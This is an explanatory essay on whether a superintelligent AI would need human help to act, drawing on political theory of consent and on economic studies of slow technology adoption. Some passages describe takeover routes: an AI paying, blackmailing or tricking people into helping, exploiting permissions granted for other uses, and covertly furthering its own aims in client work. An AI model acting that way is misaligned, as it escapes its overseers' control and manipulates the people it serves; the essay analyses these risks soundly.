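# Would a superintelligent AI need people's help, and would it get it?

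## The question and the argument in steps

Suppose an AI has designed a good water system for a city, down to the route of each pipe and the size of each pump, and the engineers who check the plans find nothing wrong. Before anyone can drink the water, the council has to approve the money, a contractor has to hire crews and close streets, and households have to accept a higher bill. The example adapts one in *Superintelligence Isn’t Enough*, an essay in which the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that cities without clean water already know what a good system looks like but lack the politics to build one.

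Forecasts about advanced AI tend to focus on how well the systems will think. But the effect of an idea also depends on who carries it out, and until now that has nearly always been people. People disagree about whether a far more intelligent machine would depend on humans in the same way. The answer affects how fast AI will change ordinary life and how dangerous a hostile AI would be.

### Terms

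Superintelligence means an AI that does far better than the best humans at nearly all thinking tasks. No system fits that description as of late 2026. *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes something close to it in detail. Its "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies and works at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. It has no body, but it can do what a person working remotely can, including writing messages, ordering materials, directing experiments and operating laboratory equipment connected to a computer. Some of these abilities already depend on people complying, since an order for materials achieves nothing until someone fills it.

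An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a browser, a payment account or a code editor. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research up to August 2026, describe a cycle in which the model chooses a step, calls a tool, observes the result and uses it to choose the next step. They divide any such system into four parts, S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model. H is the "harness", the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and permissions. E is the environment it acts on, and U is the user or institution that gives it a goal and the authority to pursue it. What an agent can bring about therefore depends on its access and authority as well as its intelligence, and a weak model with the passwords to everything may be able to do more than a brilliant one with no authority to act.

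Deploying intelligence means turning a judgement, plan or discovery into a change in the world. Human assistance, or help, is anything people supply that an AI's plan needs, including physical work, permission, money, access and belief. Both the council's vote and the digging count as help. A helper is a person who carries out or permits a step in an AI's plan, knowingly or not. A clerk who processes a purchase order without learning that an AI placed it is still a helper.

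A bottleneck is the step that sets the speed of a whole process, so speeding up the other steps saves little time. If the water system takes ten years from first sketch to running taps, and design takes one of them, then an AI that finishes the design in an afternoon still leaves about nine years of work, and a designer a thousand times better wouldn't shorten that. Amodei borrows a term from economics and asks about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a task gains from a little more intelligence. In the same way, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots.

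### The argument

With these terms, the case for expecting a superintelligence to depend on people takes four steps.

1. Intelligence changes the world only when something acts on it.
2. So far that something has mostly been people.
3. People use only part of the intelligence they already have.
4. So more intelligence will also be used slowly, unless people help an AI more readily than they help one another, or machines do the work instead.

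The opening premise is close to true by definition. It gains some content from a claim about quantities, which is that the part that acts limits what the part that thinks can achieve. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu built a model of this. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into intelligence production, which covers everything a person could do remotely, and physical production. Total output Y combines the physical output P and the intelligence output I through what economists call a constant elasticity of substitution function. In its standard form this reads

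Y = (aP^ρ + (1 − a)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the physical side and ρ measures how easily one input can stand in for the other. Hold P fixed and let I grow without limit. If ρ is negative, the two inputs are complements, the term with I shrinks towards zero, and Y approaches a ceiling of a^(1/ρ) times P. Past some point more intelligence adds almost nothing. If ρ is positive, the inputs are substitutes and Y has no ceiling.

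Much therefore depends on the sign of ρ. Kording and Marinescu take their baseline value from estimates of how labour and capital substitute for each other in manufacturing, so it is a reasonable guess by analogy, not a measurement of AI. Their physical sector includes machines as well as workers, so the model supports the claim that something has to act but leaves open whether it has to be human.

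The premise that people have mostly done the acting "so far" describes the past. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, illustrates it by comparing a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average person in present-day America, who can get drinks from across the oceans. The American is no cleverer, but benefits from what other people have discovered and stored up, and from how many of them now coordinate with one another. History cannot by itself show that people will stay necessary, and thermostats and autopilots already act on computed decisions with nobody in between.

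Fukuyama argues for the third premise, about unused intelligence, when he writes that insufficient cognitive ability is not the binding constraint on economic growth today. Even if he is right, it does not follow that AI will be put to use slowly, because "people use only part" could mean a fixed share or a fixed amount. If people act on one good idea in ten, and AI multiplies the supply of good ideas by a hundred, then people will act on a hundred times as many as before, and change will be fast. The conclusion follows only if people's capacity to act is more or less fixed, so that a council able to handle three large projects a year still handles three however many good proposals it receives. Evidence that people ignore good ideas does not always show that their capacity is limited in this way.

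Either of the two exceptions in the last step would defeat the inference. The first, about human behaviour, is that people might defer more to an AI they trust than to a colleague who gives the same advice. The second, about engineering, is that robots might dig the trench.

### Two conclusions, resting on different premises

One conclusion is that AI will change the world slowly even if it becomes extremely capable. Cowen (2025) defends a version of this view in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, arguing that inefficient and government-funded sectors will not adopt AI quickly or use it well. The other conclusion is that people could stop a hostile AI by refusing to help it, because its plans would do no harm if nobody carried them out.

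The two conclusions depend on different premises, although they sound alike and someone who accepts one may feel bound to accept the other. The conclusion that change will be slow rests mainly on the premise that people use intelligence poorly, interpreted as a limit on capacity. This is a claim about averages. Enough firms, ministries and households have to lag to slow overall change, and a few eager adopters make little difference.

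The claim that people could stop an AI by refusing to help it relies on a stronger version of the premise that people do the acting than the record supports. People would have to be indispensable, and they would have to recognise what they were being asked to do, since nobody can refuse to give help they do not know they are giving. Even then, if a plan needs ten helpers out of a population of millions, refusal fails as soon as ten agree. People often fail to act on good ideas, but this offers little protection, because a person who ignores sound advice out of habit may still do a harmful job for pay. *If Anyone Builds It*'s companion page *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* claims that an AI could get people's help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or simply asking them.

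Grace partly supports the more hopeful reading, arguing that an AI's power depends in part on what society grants it, such as legal rights, pay, a position or a hearing, and that people may grant it little. Money, allies and evident trustworthiness also help in gaining power, and an AI is not guaranteed any of them. But Grace presents this as a reason to doubt that a somewhat superhuman AI would win quickly, and still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern. Someone could therefore expect decades of slow adoption and still think that people's refusal to help is a weak defence.

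### Three kinds of limit

A plan can also take a long time for reasons unrelated to anyone's cooperation, and people who discuss AI often conflate these reasons.

More intelligence would do little to solve some problems, even with people's willing help. The weather is chaotic, which means that tiny differences in today's conditions grow into large differences later, and no forecaster can measure today's conditions exactly. Grace suspects that AI could not predict the weather much further ahead than people can, and Amodei expects only marginal gains in predicting chaotic systems in general.

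Physical processes take time. A robot would have to wait as long as a technician does for cells in a dish to grow. Amodei, who trained as a biologist, points out that laboratory protocols can involve days or weeks of waiting with no obvious way to shorten them. Many experiments also have to be done in sequence, because the design of each depends on the result of the last.

The need for people's cooperation is a separate matter. Nuclear power, one of Amodei's examples, works as a technology but has had much less effect than it might have had because of regulation or what he considers misplaced fears. Whether the fears are misplaced is debatable, but either way the delay comes from what people will allow, and it could shorten if they changed their minds.

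Most real projects meet more than one of these limits at once. In a drug trial, patients' bodies need time to respond, which no rule can change, and approvals add more time, some of which Amodei considers unnecessary. Fukuyama's essay also combines the two kinds of limit, citing both the trial and error that any new physical object requires and water-company workers who fear for their jobs. Both are reasons to expect slow change, but only the workers could refuse to help. Proving that cancer research can go no faster than cells grow therefore doesn't show whether people could stop a hostile AI by withholding help. Similarly, robots could remove the need for a digging crew without making cells divide any faster.

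Amodei thinks the limits loosen at different rates. He expects them to constrain a superintelligent AI heavily at first, but he thinks it will later find ways around many of them, for instance by inventing a laboratory method that replaces a slow animal experiment. It will not be able to get around physical laws. He rejects both the view that a superhuman AI would transform the world within days and the view that it would add very little. His position seems sensible, but it leaves the timing, which is most of what people want to know, to guesswork in each field.

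### What AI agents can do alone in late 2026

Agents already do a good deal on a computer without help, including searching the web, operating ordinary programs by mouse and keyboard, and writing and testing code. Programming suits them because, as Zhu and Cai note, tests give a partial check on the result and someone can often undo a bad change.

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It rates a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a person, then measures how long the tasks are that a model can complete. METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported fast progress in the abilities that matter for AI research and growing difficulty in measuring that progress. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The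 Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

AI models have done less well at work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

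Figures from everyday work are lower than the benchmark suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents at the company completed research tasks on their own.

| Human time the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. If METR's figure of a working week is the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time, as its earlier headline figures were, then the equivalent length inside OpenAI is a few hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that influential forecasts badly overstate what agents can do, and he adds that the gap is widening. He has a point about how much agents can do, but their success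 rate doubled in seven months on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones.

Reliability matters more as plans get longer. If an agent succeeds at each step with probability p, and its errors are independent, it completes k steps in a row with probability p^k. An agent that succeeds at 90% of steps would complete ten in a row only about 35% of the time. It therefore helps a lot to have someone catch and repair the errors, and at present people usually do this.

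The rest of the need for people comes from what the tasks involve. Benchmarks use self-contained problems, but Lee (2026) observes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that real jobs often require dealing with other people or the outside world, and that the goal may shift along the way. According to Zhu and Cai, agents turn back to people for missing information, passwords or other credentials, approval of irreversible actions, manual work, and someone to take responsibility for a judgement. None of the systems they examined specified a general protocol that an agent could use to recruit people across institutions, pay them and check their work.

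## People as the means by which intelligence acts

Human planners have long had established ways to recruit strangers, pay them and check their work. Armies, firms and ministries exist partly for this purpose. Zhu and Cai could not find an equivalent in current AI systems. An AI would bring only its intelligence, so it matters how much of what people have achieved came from such arrangements and how much came from the planners' own intelligence.

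### Shared knowledge and individual intellect

Grace thinks human power comes from inherited knowledge and better coordination. She therefore disputes a common argument for expecting AI to overpower people, which is that humans dominate other animals by being more intelligent, so something more intelligent than humans would dominate humans. In her example, Bob, an average modern American, is far ahead of Alice, a Stone Age genius, because he has both advantages. Some of the inherited knowledge comes in the form of objects, so the owner of a factory benefits from its designers' thinking without having to understand it. To coordinate with others, Bob has banks and the internet, while Alice might see several tribes meet occasionally to trade. Grace reckons that without this inheritance, human-level intelligence would take millions of lifetimes to produce a piece of rope.

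*Limits to Learning*, an essay on AI that draws on the work of the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, supports this view with cases of clever people who lacked the right culture. Arctic explorers starved because they did not know how to build igloos, hunt and make clothes as the local Inuit did. Europeans did arithmetic with Roman numerals for over a thousand years, and no European genius replaced them with anything like the Hindu-Arabic system, which arrived through translations from Arabic. The essay also claims that individual humans are barely more intelligent than chimpanzees, if at all, and differ mainly in their instinct to imitate. The examples do not support a claim that strong, because copying a long calculation correctly is itself a mental ability that chimpanzees lack.

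Grace applies the same reasoning within a single society. Someone twice as clever as anyone else alive would probably earn more and buy a larger share of the technology that everyone else buys, but would not own a phone twice as good, because one person's inventions add almost nothing to the total. As evidence, Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and notes that elected politicians seem only somewhat cleverer than the public.

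These figures are rough, and they compare humans only with one another. Grace argues that humans differ enough for the comparison to be meaningful, because the gap between the best and worst human chess players may be as large as the gap between an amateur and someone moving at random. But she takes part of that chess comparison from guesses on a web forum, and even a wide range of human ability is weak evidence about a mind far above that range.

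The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is a better test because it employed some of the cleverest people alive. Grace puts its workforce at a hundred thousand people. The work still took several years, even though John von Neumann, a mathematician with an almost mythical reputation for intelligence, joined the project. Grace accepts that some individuals may have saved it a lot of labour, but she suspects they were mostly people who managed the work rather than those who did the science.

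Most of the hundred thousand workers built and ran the plants in Tennessee and Washington State that produced the uranium and plutonium. Von Neumann worked on implosion, the use of explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates, and better thinking made a large difference there. A clever design could reduce the amount of material a bomb needed, but people still had to make it. The size of the workforce is therefore a poor measure of how much thinking the bomb took. With a thousand von Neumanns, the project might have finished the physics early and then had to wait for the plutonium.

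Grace concludes that nobody should expect an entity somewhat smarter than one person to match what a hundred thousand people do together. That conclusion is about a single mind, but Amodei expects millions of copies, and Grace accepts that a group of AI systems more capable than a large number of people could make great progress. Such a group could supply all the thinking that the Manhattan Project needed, but it would still have to get the plants built.

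### Rights and roles

If people get most of their power from the society around them, how much they get depends on their place in it. Grace therefore thinks an AI's power would depend on the rights and roles people granted it. For instance, they might refuse it a job because they prefer workers whose motives they can judge.

A human genius who sells an invention can spend the money on the next project, but if an AI did the same work, the AI's owner would normally keep both the invention and the payment. Grace notes that an AI could still gain some influence without wages. For example, an AI that writes advertisements could choose words that satisfy the client and also slightly further an aim of its own.

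Grace concedes that AI systems will probably be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and coordinating, the two advantages that put Bob ahead of Alice. Some knowledge is not on the internet, because people learn it by copying one another or inherit it as working equipment, but Grace expects AI to acquire this too if people allow it the same opportunities.

*Limits to Learning* is more sceptical about how far an AI could get on what it has already learned. The program AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human knowledge of the board game go within days, which the paper attributes to the practically unlimited number of games it could play against itself. Nobody has a simulator of that quality for the real world, so an AI attempting something unprecedented, such as taking over a country, would have to learn by failing, and people would probably notice the failures. This argument seems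 right for large, novel undertakings, but it is less convincing for the small steps that make up most plans, such as getting a supplier to bring forward a delivery, since people have left millions of written examples of how to do that.

If Grace's guess is correct, an AI's main handicap would be its lack of a recognised place in society. People control whether it gets one, at least as long as they know they are granting it.

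### Deciding and carrying out

Some people who expect advanced AI to be catastrophic draw the opposite conclusion from the same history. They argue that any government, company or skyscraper can be traced back to one person or a small group who decided that it should exist and acted on that decision. On this view, the changes began in human minds, often in just one, even though nobody can build a skyscraper just by thinking about it and large organisations may have no single person in full control. A better mind could therefore begin larger changes.

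This is compatible with Grace's view, because deciding on something, which includes having the idea, choosing a plan and giving the order, is separate from carrying it out. One developer can decide on an eighty-storey tower, but thousands of people have to build it, using ways of making steel and glass that took generations to develop. Grace is right that the ability to build lies with those people and what they inherited, but they would not have built this tower on this site if someone had not decided on it.

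Tracing things back to a decision exaggerates what deciding can do, because it starts from things that exist. Someone wanted every skyscraper that now stands, but people also wanted many that nobody built, and often the successful developers differed from the others only in having land, credit and a permit. Some large changes, such as English losing most of its case endings, happened without anyone deciding on them.

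The argument is nevertheless right that very few people need to decide, and that those who carry out a decision mostly do not reconsider it. A worker pouring concrete for an office tower may have firm views about pay and safety rails but none about whether the city needs more offices. An AI would have to get into a position to instruct such workers, or influence whoever holds that position, but it would not have to persuade thousands of them that its plan was good. Grace's evidence suggests that intelligence alone seldom wins such positions, though the people who hold them do take advice.

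### Rulers and the people who obey them

Long before AI, political writers considered how far people who make decisions depend on others. In *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, written around 1550, the French judge La Boétie asks how a single tyrant can dominate a million people. He answers that the tyrant has "only two eyes, only two hands" and relies on the people's own eyes to spy on them and their own hands to beat them. La Boétie concludes that the people don't need to fight the tyrant. If they stop supplying him with what he needs, he will lose his power, as a fire goes out when it runs out of wood.

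La Boétie spends much of the essay explaining why people so rarely stop obeying tyrants. One reason is custom, since the first generation obeys because it must and later generations obey because they have known nothing else. Games and free food also help. But he says the "mainspring and the secret of domination" is a chain of people who profit from it. Five or six people close to the tyrant share in his plunder. They have six hundred under them who also profit, and the six hundred maintain six thousand, to whom they give provinces to govern or money to manage. Below these, hundreds of thousands and even millions are tied to the tyrant in the same way. He concludes that almost as many people gain from the tyranny as would prefer to be free.

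In this arrangement, nobody has to win over a million people, or even meet them. The tyrant has to keep six people satisfied, each of those six has to satisfy a hundred, and each of the resulting six hundred has to satisfy only ten. These numbers are only illustrative.

Two centuries later the Scottish philosopher Hume made the point more generally in *Of the First Principles of Government*. The governed always have force on their side, so rulers have only opinion to support them. Opinion here means the belief that a government is useful, that it has a right to rule, and that people have a right to their property. Fear and the hope of reward add to a ruler's power but cannot create it. A tyrant alone could overpower only a few people, so people fear him only because they believe that others will obey him. His power may therefore rest on what Hume calls the "presumed opinion of others". A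 population could then obey a ruler whom nearly everyone privately rejects, because each person expects the rest to go along.

Hume gives reward a smaller role than La Boétie does. He thinks reward can tie particular people more closely to a ruler, but large numbers of people will not expect rewards from someone who has no other claim to power. This would be less of an obstacle to an AI than to a would-be king. If the AI could pay in ordinary money, its helpers would only have to trust the currency, which they already do.

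Hume also argues that a ruler needs willing support only from the few who hold the weapons, because they can force the others to obey. The sultan of Egypt or the emperor of Rome might drive ordinary subjects like animals, against their will, but he had to lead his own guards as men, by their opinion.

Hume suggests in another essay that one person's command over many probably began in war, and that habit then kept people from thinking of disobeying. In La Boétie's example, the people of Syracuse, thinking only of the danger they were in, put a general in charge of their army. They did so for a good reason and a limited purpose, but when he came back victorious he made himself king and then tyrant.

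The American political scientist Gene Sharp developed these ideas into a theory of how people can bring down governments without violence. Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, argues that a ruler's power is never intrinsic to the ruler, and he divides its sources into six:

- authority, meaning people's acceptance that the ruler has a right to command;
- the number of people who obey and help;
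- the skills and knowledge of those people;
- habits and beliefs that favour obedience;
- material resources, including money, transport and communications;
- sanctions, meaning the punishments the ruler can inflict.

All six of Sharp's sources of political power depend on cooperation. Even punishment does, because rulers need police to carry it out and the police can refuse. The more closely rulers try to control a society, the more help they need. They become ordinary people again when enough people withdraw what Sharp calls "human assistance" for long enough.

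*Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, a review essay, calls this the consent theory of power and explains that consent includes passive acquiescence. Sharp argues that even people threatened with prison or death consent when they obey, because a punishment works only if it frightens people into cooperating again. It may fail to, since soldiers in wars regularly face danger without retreating. Some people can resist in this way, but the theory relies on others doing so too, which would be hard for them.

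Sharp acknowledges that refusal has to be widespread and continue under punishment. If part of the population remains loyal, the ruler can use loyal police and soldiers against the rest. People also need organisations of their own, such as religious groups, occupational associations or town governments, because a ruler can deal with isolated individuals one by one. So rulers depend on many people, but rarely on any particular person.

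A superintelligence could itself supply most of the skills and knowledge on Sharp's list. It would have to get the other five sources of power from people or, in some cases, from machines.

### Decisions that machines already carry out

La Boétie, Hume and Sharp all assume that whoever carries out an order is a person who could refuse. In some kinds of work this has not been true for decades.

On a stock exchange, one program can read the latest prices, choose to buy and send an order within a tiny fraction of a second. Another program at the exchange matches the order with a seller, and part of a company changes hands without anyone looking at the trade. Before any of this happens, people put up the money, open the accounts and agree on rules that make an entry in the exchange's computer binding. They can also step in afterwards. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered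 within about half an hour, and some shares sold for a cent. After the market closed, people at the exchanges decided to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

A computer-controlled machine tool turns a design into a metal part. Its program lists the cutter's positions and speeds, motors move the cutter, and sensors measure its position so that the controller can correct errors. Machinists used to do this by turning handwheels and checking their work against a drawing. Someone usually still clamps the metal in place, replaces worn cutters and inspects the first part, although some workshops run the machines overnight with nobody there.

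These cases disprove the claim that a decision can change the world only if a person physically carries it out. Still, until now people have had a part in nearly every long chain of steps from a decision to its result. With automation, fewer of them perform the steps themselves, and more authorize the steps in advance or supply and maintain the machines that perform them.

People's cooperation is a weaker safeguard when machines do the work. A machinist might ask what an odd part is for, but an automated machine tool cuts whatever part its program specifies. The people who approve a trading account or buy a machine tool give their permission once, for uses they can't foresee, and they aren't there when a particular instruction arrives. An AI with access to either could use permission they meant for someone else.

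### Helpless planners or willing helpers

This history can be read as showing that intelligence is helpless without people. Von Neumann needed the plants, the developer needs the building crews, and La Boétie's tyrant would have no power without the thousands beneath him. According to Grace, the standard argument that AI will destroy humanity could be rewritten, almost line by line, as an argument that corporations will, yet people mostly manage to contain the problems corporations cause. Grace suggests that corporations may be easier to rein in because they consist of people.

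But the same history shows how readily people help carry out somebody else's plans. Most of the workers on the Manhattan Project did not know what they were making, and their help was no less useful for that. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women spent their shifts adjusting dials to keep a needle within its range. Many of them found out that they had been separating uranium for a bomb when they heard the news from Hiroshima.

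Both interpretations accept that planners need helpers, but they differ over how hard helpers are to find. The second has more evidence behind it, since cruel rulers and foolish causes have seldom run short of people. La Boétie wrote his essay because he could not understand why so many people obeyed a man they could easily have ignored. The kings of Assyria appeared in public as rarely as possible, and he believed their subjects submitted more readily because they did not know what sort of master they had, or even quite whether they had one.

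We cannot tell from this history whether people would do the same for a machine, because the planners in it were all human, and most had an office, a payroll or an inherited claim to rule. Hume observed that people come to believe in the right of any institution that is old enough, and an AI would be very new. Its newness would matter less if its instructions reached people through an employer or ministry they already obeyed.

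Grace imagines a future in which AI systems have no property and no vote but speak very persuasively, so there is a constant risk that people will voluntarily give them power. In her scenario, the main safeguard is widespread understanding of what the systems want.

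## Why people leave good ideas unused

Although people have often carried out bad plans willingly, they also leave good ones unused for decades, and Fukuyama expects this to limit what AI can achieve. He gives the example of the city water system in reply to an engineer at a leading AI company, who had suggested that advanced AI would soon bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries.

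Fukuyama lists the people who would stand in the way. Residents don't want to pay more for water. Unionised workers at the water authority don't want to lose their jobs to automation, and business owners don't want crews tearing up the street outside their businesses. The finance minister has other priorities and can't raise taxes. Many poor countries also have "water mafias", which buy water where it is cheap, resell it at extortionate prices and are ready to use violence against anyone who interferes. Fukuyama grants that a superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles, but says it would have no way to overcome them.

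Fukuyama's essay also describes material limits that would remain even if nobody refused to help. He argues that if China, America and Europe grew by 10% a year, they would soon run out of farmland, water and energy. He adds that software spreads far more easily than physical products, and that two decades of success by software companies have misled people about how quickly the benefits of AI will spread. He still expects AI to bring huge gains in productivity.

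An idea can go unused for at least five reasons:

- the people who could use it do not know about it, or do not know what it would do for them;
- the people who would have to act gain nothing by acting;
- someone who would lose by it is able to block it;
- the money, equipment or parts it needs are missing;
- the people who hear about it do not trust the source.

In Fukuyama's example of a city, the workers and the water sellers block the plan because they would lose from it, and the minister doesn't have the money. Nobody there lacks technical knowledge, so Fukuyama thinks more intelligence would not help. Other cases have a different mix of causes, and a cleverer adviser could remove some of them.

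### Not knowing

In an experiment on large Indian textile firms, lack of knowledge was the main obstacle to better management. For *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave free management advice to randomly chosen plants and compared them with other plants. The experiment included only 17 firms, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*. Each firm's management was first diagnosed, and a major international consulting firm then helped for four months, according to a policy brief by Bloom (2011), also titled *Does management matter?*

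The plants that received the help became 17% more productive in the first year, and their owners had opened more plants within three years. Innovation Growth Lab, which collects trials of this kind, reports that quality defects fell by about a third and annual profit rose by about $325,000. The consultants charged the project a reduced rate of $75,000 a plant, which a gain of that size would repay within months.

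The firms could have made these changes years earlier. Bloom and colleagues conclude that they didn't mainly because they lacked information. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues explain in a 2011 working paper of the same title that many firms at first did not know that the practices existed or what effect they had. Competition had not driven the badly managed firms out of business, because limits on managers' time kept better firms from expanding to replace them.

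The firms lacked advice, so a better adviser could help them a great deal, but an accurate list of faults was not enough to get the more complex practices started. Firms in the comparison group also received the diagnosis, and Innovation Growth Lab notes that they typically did not adopt practices such as daily quality meetings and clearly defined roles. The other firms had someone working with them for months. AI might one day offer that kind of coaching to thousands of factories at a price they could afford.

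The shortage of managers' time is a separate problem. The argument that change will be slow depends on people having a roughly fixed capacity to act, and something like that limit did hold back the better firms in the Indian textile industry. A new source of advice would ease the shortage only if it also took over some of the managers' work.

### When the people doing the work would lose

*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017) studied football factories in Sialkot, Pakistan, whose owners did hear about a better method but still did not use it. The city makes about 30 million footballs a year. Workers press a metal die into sheets of artificial leather to cut the panels, 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons for a standard ball. Hexagons fit together with little waste, but pentagons leave gaps, and cutters typically wasted 20% to 24% of the sheet. The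 researchers designed a die that packed the pentagons more tightly, so a cutter could get about 272 from a sheet instead of about 250.

The die lowered total costs by roughly 1%, in an industry with profit margins of about 8%. The median firm would save about $413 a month, enough to recover all the costs of switching in 43 days. In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms and showed their cutters how to use it. They expected it to catch on quickly. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 had used it to make more than 1,000 balls.

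The researchers asked firms why they had not adopted the die, and 10 of the 18 that answered said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling to use it. More than 90% of firms in Sialkot paid cutters by the piece, and the new die was slower, at least at first, so cutters would earn less per hour while the owner kept the savings on material. Some cutters therefore told their employers that the die had little value.

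This is an example of the principal–agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone to do what you want when you cannot fully see what they do. ("Agent" here means the person hired, not an AI agent.) Atkin and colleagues built a model of it in which the owner first sets a piece rate. A new tool then appears, and only the cutter knows which of three kinds it is:

- a tool that is slower and saves no material;
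- a tool that is slower but saves enough material to be worth using;
- a tool that is faster and costs the same to use.

The cutter tells the owner whether a new tool is good, and the owner decides whether to adopt it. The tool may be faster, slower but less wasteful of material, or slower and useless. Under a fixed piece rate the cutter benefits only from speed, so he recommends the faster tool and advises against both slower ones. The owner may know this and still do best to follow his advice, because they agree about the faster tool and the useless one, and if the owner ignored him he would miss the faster one. But by following the advice, the owner also turns down the slower tool that saves material.

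The owner could avoid this by promising higher pay for using tools that save material. Suppose the promise costs G to arrange, including any resentment it causes, and a material-saving tool would bring a benefit of B. If the owner puts the chance of such a tool's appearing at q, the promise is worth making only when, roughly,

G < qB

If such tools rarely appear (q is small), an owner may reasonably not bother with the promise, and then lose out when one does appear. In practice, owners hardly discussed the matter with their workers. When the researchers asked owners why they had not tied pay to the new die, the most common answer was that workers would expect more incentives in future.

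To test this explanation, the researchers ran a second experiment in September 2013 with the 31 original firms still in business. They reminded all of them about the die. At 15 firms, chosen at random, they also explained the conflict over pay to the owner and offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, about a month's earnings, for showing the owner that they could use the die. Thirteen firms in each group had not yet adopted it. Within six months, five of the 13 that received the offer had adopted the die, and none of the other 13 had.

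These numbers are small, so the researchers checked all 25,872,000 ways they could have divided the firms between the groups, and none would have produced a larger estimated effect. The bonus might also have worked simply by covering part of the cost of switching, which would make this a case of missing money. But cost alone would explain the firms' earlier refusal only if most of them faced interest rates above 13.8% a month, and they reported rates of 9% to 25% a year.

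A visit to one factory illustrates what the bonus changed. The owner believed the new die produced only two to four extra pentagons per sheet. His cutter privately told the researchers it was 10 to 12, but repeated the lower figure when the owner asked. The owner told him to demonstrate, and the cutter got 275 pentagons from a sheet in under two and a half minutes. The firm later adopted the die.

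Better geometry would have made no difference in Sialkot. The cutting pattern had appeared in a mathematics journal in 1990, and anyone could find it on Wikipedia. A cleverer adviser might have noticed the problem with pay sooner than the researchers, who took more than a year, and might also have looked for improvements that benefited the cutters. One such improvement was a die that cut two pentagons at once, which made the work faster. Firms in Sialkot had begun using it in 1994. All 14 owners who could recall the timing said they had adopted it within six months of hearing about it, and 23 of 24 recalled no resistance from cutters.

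Amit Khandelwal, one of the researchers, suggests in Columbia Business School's *Soccernomics* that employers who want workers to be truthful about new technology may need to share its benefits with them. Sharing them would not have been expensive in Sialkot. Even if cutting the pentagons took twice as long and the firm paid for all the extra time, its costs would rise by about 0.15%, while the saved material would reduce them by 0.98%. In the tests, the cutters took only about 27% longer than usual.

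### When the old equipment still works

Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors, and here ignorance and resistance had less to do with the delay. London and New York had generating stations by 1881, but in 1900 there was still little visible evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, according to History News Network. Electric motors supplied under 5% of the power that drove factory machinery around 1900 and reached half only in the 1920s, according to figures from the economic historian Paul David cited in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

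A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned shafts and belts that drove every machine. Owners therefore stacked the floors around the engine and arranged the machines to suit the belts more than the order of the work. When they switched to electricity, they at first replaced only the engine and kept the shafts and belts, which gained them little. They gained more when they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines to suit the work. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) dates the whole change to between 1880 and 1930 and finds that it let industry produce more for each unit of capital and labour.

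David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, looked at the slow electrification of factories because economists could not understand why computers had done so little for measured productivity. In the passage that Faster, Please! quotes, he attributes much of the delay to the "unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants" built for steam or water power.

Waiting could make sense, as in this invented example. An old factory costs $100,000 a year to run. A new electric one would cost $80,000 a year to run, plus $30,000 a year to pay for the building and machines. The owner has already paid for the old factory, so keeping it saves $10,000 a year. Someone starting from nothing would have to pay for a building either way and would choose the electric one. Both owners understand electricity equally well, but the first will probably switch only when the old plant wears out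 or the new one becomes much cheaper.

This cause belongs with missing money and parts, although the obstacle was often that the owner already had a factory. A cleverer adviser in 1890 could have drawn the improved layout decades early, and factories built after that would have benefited at once. But owners of sound buildings would not have found it profitable to demolish them for the new layout, so the adviser would also have had to find a cheaper way to convert them. How quickly owners could use the idea therefore depended partly on how long factories lasted.

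### Delays across countries

Electrification was not unusually slow. The adoption lag is the time between a method's becoming available and its coming into general use. Economists have estimated a similar measure for many inventions, the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found an average of 45 years, with large differences between technologies and between countries. *How do new technologies diffuse?* later covered 31 technologies and 139 countries and put the average at 41 years.

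Both found that the delay has shortened. Marginal Revolution's *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (2018) discusses related research in which the average lag was 130 years for a spinning machine from 1779 and 110 years for a type of ship from 1788. If people's capacity to take up new methods were fixed, lags should not have shortened while the number of inventions grew. Better transport and communications have presumably helped by making inventions easier to hear about or buy.

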